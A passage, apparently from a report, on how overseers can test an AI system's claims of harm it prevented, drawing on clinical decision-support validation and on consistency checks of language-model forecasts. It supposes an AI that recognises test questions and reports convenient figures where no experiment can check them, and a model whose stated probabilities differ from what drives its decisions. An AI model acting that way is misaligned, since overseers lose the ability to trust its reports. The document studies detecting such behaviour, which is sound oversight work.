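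Comparing patients of the same severity removes some of the chance variation and reduces the number of patients needed in each equal group from 1,470 to about 990. The hospital could also randomise only severe patients, for whom the system's figures predict a fall from 70% to 60%. That would require about 350 patients in each group but leave the drug's effect on mild cases untested.

Language models can help here even if their forecasts are poor. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a model's predictions to account for some of the variation between cases. Because these experiments assign treatment at random, bad predictions do not bias the result. In a study of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations, one version of the method improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more cases would have.

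The choice of baseline also matters. Mortality under the hospital's doctors is already 36%, and a trial would need about 36,000 patients in each group to distinguish that from 35%. A developer who claims a small improvement on current practice may be right, but a single hospital will never have enough patients to confirm it.

### Ethical limits and rare disasters

Withholding a drug at random is hard to justify if doctors already know it saves lives. Researchers usually accept randomisation when informed people are genuinely unsure which option is better, patients agree to take part, and someone monitors the results and can stop the trial early. The developer's confidence is not enough to settle which option is better, since the study is meant to check the developer's claim. Trials of clinical decision support follow these rules, but online companies often run A/B tests much less formally.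 *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) lists possible harm to users among the drawbacks of live tests, along with engineering work and weeks of waiting.

An overseer can limit the risk by randomising only where the options look similar, or where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in the example of small purchases. But the results apply only to such cases. Letting through some purchases under $50 shows little about how much would have been lost if blocked transfers of $500,000 had gone through, because the larger transfers may involve different criminals and methods.

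Experiments mostly cannot check estimates about rare disasters. Testing a claim that a system halves the risk of a fatal accident from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 would take about 235,000 cases in each group. A small study with no accidents is weak evidence of safety, because even 1,000 cases without one are compatible with a true risk of up to about three in 1,000. For the worst outcomes, such as large cyberattacks, nobody could responsibly let a random share go ahead to check an AI agent's claim that it prevented one. Overseers can randomise for earlier and less serious events, such as false alarms about suspicious logins, but they then have to assume that a system's accuracy on those events is some guide to its accuracy on disasters.

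### Whether success carries over

Experiments tend to cover questions where the outcomes are common, the delays are short and the risks are tolerable. The claims that an overseer most wants to check often have none of these features, so a method that matches experimental results well may be less reliable for those claims.

A method can become less reliable even on similar new questions, as happened with the second survey in LaLonde's data. Koyun found that a method for keeping forecast errors within a stated limit stopped working reliably on later trials, although forecasts it rated as more certain still tended to be more accurate.

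Wang and colleagues describe a cautious way to study people whom a trial left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. Researchers first use records to reproduce the result of a good trial, then apply the same written procedure to the excluded group. Agreement with the trial makes a serious fault in the data or the procedure less likely, but researchers still have to assume that there is no new confounding in the new group. For example, doctors may have special reasons for giving a drug to a pregnant woman that they never record.

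An overseer can partly measure how much accuracy a method loses on unfamiliar questions by testing it on kinds of experiment its developer did not use to build it. If a model trained on heart and cancer trials predicts infection trials much less accurately, the overseer should expect at least as large a drop on questions even less like its training data. The tests should also involve effects of about the same size as the one in dispute, because distinguishing 10% mortality from 40% is no evidence that a method can distinguish 35% from 40%.

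Unlike a regression method, an AI system may recognise a test question whose result is already known and forecast carefully on it, while giving convenient figures in a dispute that no experiment will settle. The overseer can make test questions harder to recognise by mixing them into the system's ordinary work and wording them like real requests for approval. Even so, a capable model may infer that the most serious cases are not tests, because nobody could have run an experiment on them.

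## How clinical decision support is validated

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses predictions or recommendations about individual patients. Researchers test it in stages, from studies of old records to trials with patients. Many of these programs only predict. A program may estimate a patient's risk of death at 62% and leave the staff to infer that treatment would lower it. That inference is the counterfactual claim, and testing the prediction does not test it.

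### Risk under usual care and risk under a treatment

In the hospital's records, 310 of the 500 severely ill patients died, or 62%. A program that predicted 62% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the share of patients who die. But the 62% is an average of the risk with the drug (60%) and the risk without it (70%), weighted by the four in five severely ill patients who received the drug. At a hospital where doctors gave the drug to only one in five, 68% would die, and the program would underestimate the risk even though the patients and the drug were the same.

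An ordinary decision support program predicts P(Y = 1 | X), where Y = 1 means the patient dies and X is the patient's recorded characteristics. This is the risk under whatever treatment such patients usually get. A claim about avoided harm requires P(Y(a) = 1 | X), the risk if the patient gets a specified treatment a, for both the action and the baseline.

Confusing a person's risk without treatment with the risk recorded among people who may have been treated can lead to bad advice. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) discusses US guidelines that recommend cholesterol-lowering statins to certain adults whose risk of cardiovascular disease without statins exceeds 7.5%. Many people in the available records started statins after researchers had measured their risk factors. Suppose a group has a 9% risk without statins, four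 in five of them start taking statins, and the drugs cut the risk by a quarter. The recorded risk is then 7.2%, and a program trained on these records would tell similar people that they do not need statins.

*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) used records of 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant to predict each person's risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. A single figure for risk under usual care would depend mainly on how many people got a transplant.

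### Checking predictions about a specified treatment

One simple check compares a program's predictions for "no drug" with what happened to the patients who did not get the drug. Suppose a basic program ignores severity and predicts that 40% of patients would die without the drug, which is the correct average for the hospital if severity is the only confounder. Only 22% of the untreated patients died, because most of them were mild cases, so the program seems to predict nearly twice as many deaths as it should. A program that predicted 22% would pass the check but badly underestimate how many of the hospital's patients would die without the drug.

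Importance weights correct for this, as they do in off-policy evaluation. Each of the 70 deaths among untreated severe patients counts five times, and each of the 40 among untreated mild patients counts 1.25 times. The weighted total is 400 deaths in 1,000 patients, so the program's average is right.

The same weights can correct other measures of accuracy. Boyer and colleagues estimate the average squared error of a prediction pᵢ under treatment a as

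(1/n) Σ [I(Aᵢ = a) / e(Xᵢ)] × (Yᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where I(Aᵢ = a) is 1 if patient i got treatment a and 0 otherwise, and e(Xᵢ) is the chance that such a patient would get it. For a program that correctly predicts 70% and 10% mortality without the drug, this gives 0.15. The untreated patients alone give 0.114, which flatters the program because outcomes in mild cases are easier to predict. The program itself doesn't have to use severity, but the validation records must contain it.

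An uncorrected test can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong model. Boyer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in which about half the people started treatment, and compared a model that ignored treatment with one fitted to predict outcomes if nobody was treated.

| Model | Error on outcomes as recorded | True error if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Fitted for no treatment | 5.5 | 1.0 |

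The weighted test gave the right answer for both. The results were less clear on real statin data from 4,149 people. A model that ignored statins generally underestimated the risk without them, as expected. But three methods of correcting the test estimated that model's error at 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. These estimates should agree if the models behind the three methods are right. An overseer who saw only one estimate would not know that at least one of those models was probably wrong.

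Treatment often changes over time, and Keogh and van Geloven extend the check to handle such changes. They follow each patient only until the patient departs from the treatment being evaluated, then weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of having kept to it. The method still requires overlap and no hidden confounding. When Keogh and van Geloven broke such assumptions in simulations, the weighted check became biased, but it was less biased than the simple check in 58 of 64 comparisons.

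Their results for the liver predictions show how much such a check can establish.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk within three years | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk, after weighting | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.561 |

Concordance is the share of pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk died or left the list sooner, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Both averages are close to the weighted outcomes, which supports the claim that transplants prevent a great deal of harm. The predictions also distinguish fairly well between people who would do better or worse without a transplant, but they hardly distinguish who would do badly with one. The evidence is therefore much weaker for claims that a particular patient would have gained more from a transplant than another patient would.

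### Accurate predictions that cause harm

When doctors act on a program's predictions, they change the outcomes that evaluators later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those who a program predicts will live longest. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the program predicts short survival for them and the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

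The paper's example has no figures, so suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Survive six months, everyone treated | Survive six months, program in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the program | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two groups apart. Here the AUC rises because the program's use led to 20 more deaths among patients it had predicted would do badly. A developer could truthfully report that the program discriminates better in practice than in testing.

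Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a treatment helps everyone to some degree and a hospital withdraws it from patients with a poor outlook. Their proof covers a simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Doctors do make such decisions in practice, using prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome.

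Checking calibration would reveal the change in this example, because the program predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if such a program is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment did not change or it changed only where the change made no difference. So a developer can't claim both that predictions of risk under the old care stayed accurate after launch and that acting on them saved lives, unless something else changed at the same time and hid the effect.

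Retraining the program on new records removes the gap between predicted and actual survival that would have served as a warning sign. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A program predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. These patients go without it and die. The retrained program predicts 0%, which fits the new records perfectly and seems to show that ECMO would have been futile.

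*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If 100 patients are accurately given a 9% chance of surviving with ECMO, and all go without it and die, about nine of them would have lived with it and the rest would have died anyway. Their records look the same, so neither the hospital nor the families can tell which patients ECMO would have saved.

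*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor outlook. The second suggestion helps only if such patients exist. Doctors may also continue treating mainly those who seem stronger than their records indicate, which would make the treatment look better than it is.

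### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning has the opposite problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will go into shock unless staff treat them. A program flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and prompt treatment prevents shock in 40 of the 80.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | With prompt treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 | 20 |
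| Share of alerts followed by shock | 40% | 20% |
| Share of shock cases flagged in advance | 80% | 67% |

The program's predictions are as good as before, but its measured accuracy has fallen because its warnings help prevent the events it predicts. A hospital that judged it by these figures might switch it off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which successful warnings made the share of cases flagged look about 40% lower than it was, and the share of correct alerts about 65% lower.

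The same effect gives the developer of a bad program an excuse. A second program whose alerts are right only 20% of the time and prevent nothing would have the same records, with 40 flagged cases and 20 others. The developer could say that many of the apparent false alarms were patients whom the program saved, and no one could refute this from the alert records alone. The two programs differ only in how many patients would have gone into shock without the alerts, which is 100 for the first and 60 for the second.

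Ansari and colleagues estimate that missing number from the extra treatment that the alerts led to:

events avoided = (effect of treatment × share treated after launch) − (effect of treatment × share treated before launch).

The treatment effect is the average among the people treated in each period. If the hospital treated 10% of patients before and 26% after, and treatment lowers the risk of shock by 25 percentage points in both periods, the alerts prevented shock in 4% of patients, or 40 per 1,000. Adding these 40 cases back gives the correct figure for the first program, 40%. If treatment lowers the risk by only 12.5 points, the alerts prevented 20 cases per 1,000 and the correct figure is 30%.

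The correction worked well in simulation, where Ansari and colleagues could estimate the treatment's effect properly. In practice, someone has to estimate the effect from records, at the risk of hidden confounding. The method also assumes that the software influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. It cannot settle a dispute about avoided harm by itself, but it shows that the answer depends on how well the treatment works and how many more people got it.

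### Testing on other hospitals' records

After testing a program on the records they used to build it, developers should test it on patients from elsewhere. The sepsis model from Epic, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, is a well-known example of why this stage matters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies totaling 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so at worst the model did no better than chance.

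Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These are much better than the first version's, but accuracy varied between institutions, and few of the many alerts staff received were correct.

If a claim of avoided harm depends on the software recognising who is in danger, an outside test can refute it. Passing the test is only a first step towards proving the claim, because a program can recognise sepsis perfectly and still save nobody if doctors already know or have no better treatment to offer. Evaluators should also ask whether staff saw the alerts during the test, since treatment that prevented the predicted harm could have lowered the measured accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues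 raise this possibility as an explanation for poor results in outside tests.

### Silent running

In a silent trial, the program runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. This can expose faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting blocked, swollen kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

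*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software for running such models inside a hospital's record system and mentions another fault that silent running can catch. Developers sometimes exclude patients from the test data based on facts that nobody could have known when the prediction was made. The model then looks good on a group of patients that no hospital could identify in advance.

Silent running also helps overseers check later claims about harm. Staff cannot react to the program's predictions, so the predictions cannot become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The hospital gets a record of which patients the program would have flagged and how they fared under ordinary care. If the developer later says that the alerts halved deaths among flagged patients, the overseer can at least check the death rate without alerts. However, silent running does not show how those patients would have fared if staff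 had acted on the alerts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) also cites a review which found that silent trials vary widely in how they are run and have no formal guidance.

### Small live evaluations

The next stage tests whether clinicians follow the advice. In the hospital example, 100 of every 1,000 patients are severe cases who now go without the drug. Giving everyone the drug would save ten more lives than the doctors' present practice, all among those 100. If doctors follow the system's advice for only half of them, the advice would save five.

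Counting the decisions an AI system changed can therefore set an upper limit on claims about the harm it prevented. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* cites a study of live meetings of cancer specialists in which AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. If the other 86% of recommendations would have been the same without the AI, it is very unlikely to have prevented any harm to those patients.

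Early live studies usually lack a fair comparison group. The same review describes a Danish program that predicted patients' risk of death after bowel cancer surgery and gave riskier patients more intensive preparation and care. Severe complications affected 19.1% of patients in the program and 28.0% under standard care. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the difference. Even if the program caused the whole difference, the extra care might have helped just as much if doctors had chosen the patients themselves.

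A larger study of warnings about cardiac arrest shows how the choice of comparison groups can create an apparent benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 35,627 admissions to general wards over a year, and the software issued alerts for 2,906 of them. Staff could choose whether to respond. The researchers compared the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the remaining 1,497, whom they called the usual-care group. Cardiac arrest rates were 1.06% (15 arrests) and 2.07% (31 arrests). After adjustment for recorded differences, the risk ratio was 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.88. Deaths in hospital were also lower.

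These figures are weak evidence that the alerts prevented arrests. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would be counted in the usual-care group because of the arrest. Unless the analysis allowed for this, eight such patients would account for about half of the difference. Staff may also have ignored alerts for patients they thought were beyond help. The baseline is also wrong for the developer's purpose. Both groups had the software, so the figures only compare responding to an alert with not responding. A hospital deciding whether to buy the product needs to know what happens on wards without it.

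### Randomised trials with patient outcomes

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, which randomly assign whole groups of caregivers to work with or without the software. This avoids a problem with randomising individual patients: a doctor who learns from alerts about some patients may start treating the others differently too.

The disadvantage of randomizing whole wards is that the trial needs more patients. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With m patients in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomizes individuals. For wards of 100 patients, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the number needed. To detect the fall from 40% to 35% mortality, the hospital would need roughly 2,900 patients in each group instead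 of 1,470.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for a trial that should give better evidence on cardiac arrest warnings. The trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which every cluster eventually adopts the software, in random order. The main outcome is cardiac arrest in hospital. The researchers also plan to record what staff do after alerts, such as moving patients to intensive care early, which would help explain any benefit.

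A few randomised trials have measured deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one with 15,965 patients under 39 doctors. In one of the two groups, doctors received a report and a warning when software classified a patient's heart tracing as showing a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the other. The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.90).

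About seven fewer patients per 1,000 died in the group with warnings. If the groups were of similar size, the 95% interval runs from about one to 13. This supports the claim that the warnings saved lives on average, compared with the same doctors working without them. The same doctors seem to have treated both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the warnings to patients without them, which would make the measured benefit too small.

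Other trials have found little or no benefit. The same review describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without a language model. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without. Current models are much stronger, but even a large gap would have been weak evidence about avoided harm, because the cases were standardised exercises with no real patients. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025) found six eligible studies, half of them randomised, and only three of the six reported clear improvements.

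Evaluators also often measure something other than harm. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) includes a study of 20,506 patients in which automatic prompts raised the share with a recorded conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. The increase may well be worthwhile, but a developer who claims that the prompts spared patients unwanted treatment needs evidence about the treatment they later received. The review also reports that systems built into clinicians' routines gave clearer benefits than passive alerts, so a trial result may not carry over to a hospital that installs the same model differently.

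### Monitoring after launch

A trial result can go out of date as patients, treatments and staff habits change. Hospitals usually check whether the predictions remain accurate, but this can mislead them in both of the ways described above. They should also track how treatment changes and how patients do. Even then, a fall in deaths after the system is introduced may have another cause, such as a mild winter.

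Withholding the software's output from a few randomly chosen patients would give a cleaner comparison. Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the software and it has become standard care.

*DEPLOYR* mentions regression discontinuity, which can estimate the effect of alerts without withholding them from patients who would normally trigger them. Suppose software issues an alert only when the predicted risk reaches 10%. Patients with predicted risks of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost alike, but only the second group triggers alerts. If 10% of patients just below the threshold suffer an arrest and 7% of those just above it do, the alerts probably prevented about three arrests per 100 patients near the threshold. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the comparison fails if staff use the same threshold to trigger another kind of care.

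### What reporting standards and regulators require

Medical journals and researchers have agreed on checklists for studies of clinical decision support software. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 main items for studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers should report, "if relevant", which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. This helps an overseer see whether a predicted risk refers to usual care or to a specified treatment. But no item requires an estimate of what would have happened under an alternative. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that researchers also need not report how treatment prompted by the predictions might affect the model's later performance.

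DECIDE-AI covers small live evaluations and emphasizes safety and how people use the system. Researchers following its checklist, which is reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, should describe current standard practice and the system's intended effect, including on patients. An overseer can use the description of standard practice to identify the baseline, but it provides no evidence about the results of that practice. According to *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation* (2022), these small evaluations are meant to prepare for larger trials.

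The SPIRIT-AI checklist covers the protocols of trials of AI systems, and CONSORT-AI covers the reports. A trial with a randomised control group provides evidence about what would happen under the alternative, and that evidence comes from the trial's design. Both checklists are reporting standards, so a weak study can comply with them fully, and compliance cannot make up for the lack of a suitable comparison.

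In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explaining which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device under a 2016 law. The law sets four criteria. The first three concern the data the software analyses and what it is for. The fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. None of the four requires evidence of how patients would have fared under a different treatment.

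Letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation could still help if that basis includes the comparison. A doctor who saw the hospital's records alongside the recommendation to treat everyone would notice that patients with mild cases gained nothing from the drug, but would not notice this from "35% instead of 40%" alone.

National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Evidence about alternatives matters most for this kind of output, because the clinician sees no other option. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the new document. Software that counts as a device may still need FDA authorisation, and the evidence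 required varies with the product. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the principles of both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency for monitoring after approval concentrated on predictive performance.

### Using the same tests outside medicine

Hospitals can validate decision support because they see many similar patients, record important outcomes such as death, and have treatment guidelines that provide a reasonably clear baseline. Some other uses of AI share enough of these features to be validated in a similar way. A payment company, for example, can run a new fraud filter silently while the old one still determines which payments are blocked. Customers' later complaints will show how many of the payments flagged only by the new filter were fraudulent.

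Engineers sometimes have an advantage over doctors because they can test a warning after acting on it. If software warns that a disk is about to fail and a technician replaces it, the warning can look like a false alarm, as it can when a treated patient never goes into shock. But the technician can keep the old disk running on a test bench and see whether it fails.

Language-model agents that carry out varied tasks are harder to validate this way. Two requests to tidy a company's files may have little in common, and there may be no record of whether a deleted document was later needed. There is also no agreed standard for what a careful assistant would have done. An overseer can partly supply one by setting a default action in advance, such as stopping to ask the user, and requiring the developer to measure avoided harm against it.

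Trials also take so long that AI developers replace their models before the results are available. Balcarcel and colleagues raise this problem for hospital software, which may be out of date by the time the results of a multi-year trial are reported. For agents, short trials repeated with each major version would be more useful than a single long trial, provided the harm in question is common enough to appear in a few weeks.

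## Evidence from the AI system itself: its reasoning, consistency and behaviour

An overseer who can't wait for a trial can still question the system that made the claim. The answers bear on whether the system believes its estimate and, separately, on whether the estimate is true. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, but the overseer only needs "believes" to mean that the same estimate also explains the system's decisions.

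Sincerity does not make an estimate accurate. A system that relied on the hospital's raw totals would sincerely report that the drug raises deaths from 22% to 50%, and one that adjusted for severity but had no record of frailty could sincerely report that a useless drug saves five lives in every hundred. A system that invented figures of 40% and 35% to win approval could be right by chance.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a decision-maker can be wrong in good faith, whereas a model may state probabilities that differ from whatever governs its decisions, for example because training has distorted its reports. The distinction still matters because better data can correct an honest mistake, while misreporting is a reason to distrust all of the system's estimates, including those that nobody can check.

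### Estimates that cannot all be true

An overseer can test a set of estimates without knowing any outcomes by checking whether the estimates could all be true at once. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten rules of probability into automatic tests. The table applies four of these tests to the hospital and adds one for estimates of harm.

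| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | If 35% die with the drug, 65% survive |
| A total is the weighted average of its parts | 60% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, in equal numbers, make 35% |
| A narrower event is no more likely than a wider one | Death within a month is no more likely than death within a year |
| New wording does not change the answer | "Without the drug" and "if the doctor withholds the drug" get the same death rate |
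| Patients saved minus patients killed equals the fall in deaths | If deaths fall by 5 points and the drug kills 2%, it saves 7% |

Suppose one system gives the hospital the first set of estimates below, and another gives the second.

| | Inconsistent set | Consistent set | Truth, if hidden frailty explains the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die if nobody gets the drug | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| Die if everyone gets it | 35% | 35% | 36% |
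| Saved by the drug | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Killed by the drug | 2% | 0% | 0% |

In the inconsistent set, the drug saves 10 points more than it kills, yet deaths fall by only 5 points. The errors in the four numbers must account for this 5-point gap, so at least one number is wrong by 1.25 points or more. But the contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong, whether the drug works, or whether the system was dishonest.

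The consistent set passes every test in the table, even though three of its four numbers are false. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a more extreme example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*: a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question would pass several of their checks.

The same arithmetic can check estimates made after an action against those made before it. Suppose a system predicts that 400 of 1,000 patients would die without a drug and 350 with it. Everyone gets the drug, and 350 die, as predicted. The system then states that those 350 would have died anyway and that half of the 650 survivors would have died without the drug. This implies 675 deaths without the drug instead of 400. Unless new information about the patients has emerged, at least one of the two estimates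 is wrong.

For a single patient, estimates made before and after the outcome can legitimately differ. If she survives, that is evidence that she was less ill than she looked, so her estimated risk without the drug should probably fall. Across many patients, these revisions should roughly cancel out when the results match the forecast. An overseer therefore needs a batch of cases to detect exaggeration in the later estimates.

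### How consistent language models are

Early reasoning models did badly on such checks. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the contradiction was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks that compared an event with its opposite, 56% of those that reworded a question, and 27% of those that required a narrower event to be no more likely than a wider one.

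Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including much newer ones, on forecasts of a share's return the next day. Each model gave probabilities for 14 related events, each in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated how much someone could win with a Dutch book, a set of bets against those probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three events, betting for the first two and against the combination, wins 1.1 cents in every outcome. This guaranteed profit per dollar staked also corresponds to the minimum error, since at least one of the three probabilities must be wrong by 1.1 percentage points or more.

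By this measure, the average error provable from inconsistency alone ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less across the models than consistency did. Average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

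GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself more when the request included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The most disruptive remarks increased its contradictions about tenfold. Repeating the questions would not have exposed the problem, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

The contradictions almost vanished when the model saw all 14 questions together. An overseer should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, since a system that sees them together can make its answers consistent without having a better basis for any of them. The test doesn't require known outcomes, so it also worked on forecasts for a day ten years away and is suitable for counterfactual estimates, whose outcomes can never be observed.

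Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions on particular checks, but this didn't reliably improve the forecasts' accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Training a system to pass an overseer's tests may therefore only make its mistakes harder to detect.

### Tests of counterfactual reasoning

Researchers have established the answers to some counterfactual questions through experiments or careful comparisons. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) collects 40 such questions about the effects of real policies. One concerns nurseries that began fining parents for collecting their children late, after which more parents came late. Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompt styles, giving 8,000 answers.

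| Model | Correct, all 40 cases | Correct, 26 cases asking for the direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 51.7% |

The second column is the better guide because the other 14 cases asked yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to at least 13 of them was no. A model that always answered no would have scored at least 93% on them. Newer models have since outperformed all four.

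The models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so taking the majority of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. On the question about nursery fines, only 39% of answers were right. An overseer who asked such a model the same question ten times and got ten matching answers could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that the answer was right.

Changing the description revealed a weakness that repetition had not revealed. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the 26 cases fell from 72% to 34%, about the level of guessing, even though the facts of each policy were the same. A claim of avoided harm is worth testing the same way, by suggesting in one version that the alternative was harmless and in another that it was disastrous.

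The study measured whether models got the direction of an average effect right, not its size. The policies were well known enough that the published results were probably in the models' training data, although models did no better on more widely cited studies.

Many disputed claims concern broader questions with no established answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 64.6%, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. Half of the score depended on whether an answer's text supported the causal links that GPT-5.4 had extracted from it, and the other half on whether the answer covered the mechanisms and constraints that the question called for.

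Neither half measured whether the predicted outcome would have happened. A careful argument for a false conclusion could score well, and some of the failures may have occurred because GPT-5.4 extracted the links incorrectly. The scores are useful evidence about gaps in explanations, but an overseer can't treat 64.6% as the probability that a counterfactual claim is true.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a consistency check designed for counterfactual reasoning that needs no examples with known answers. Rejecting answers that failed the check improved the performance of several model families on reasoning tasks. A model can work out the answers to those tasks from the question, but the hospital's records may not contain enough information to work out the drug's effect.

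### What decisions reveal about beliefs

If a system believes its stated probabilities, they should help predict what it does. Yamin and colleagues derived two tests of this that don't require knowing the system's goals, as long as those goals concern the outcome in question.

One test checks whether a system's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a system gives 200 patients the same 30% risk of a disease, but in separate sessions recommends treatment for only 100 of them. If 40% of those 100 turn out to have the disease, compared with 20% of the others, the recommendations separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients, so the stated 30% left out something that guided them.

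The other test checks whether the system more often chooses actions suited to ill patients as the stated risk rises.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to four medical tasks and four models or settings. In all 16 combinations, decisions carried some information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, though often not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In nine combinations, decisions clearly moved in the right direction as stated risk rose. One clearly failed, and the other six were inconclusive.

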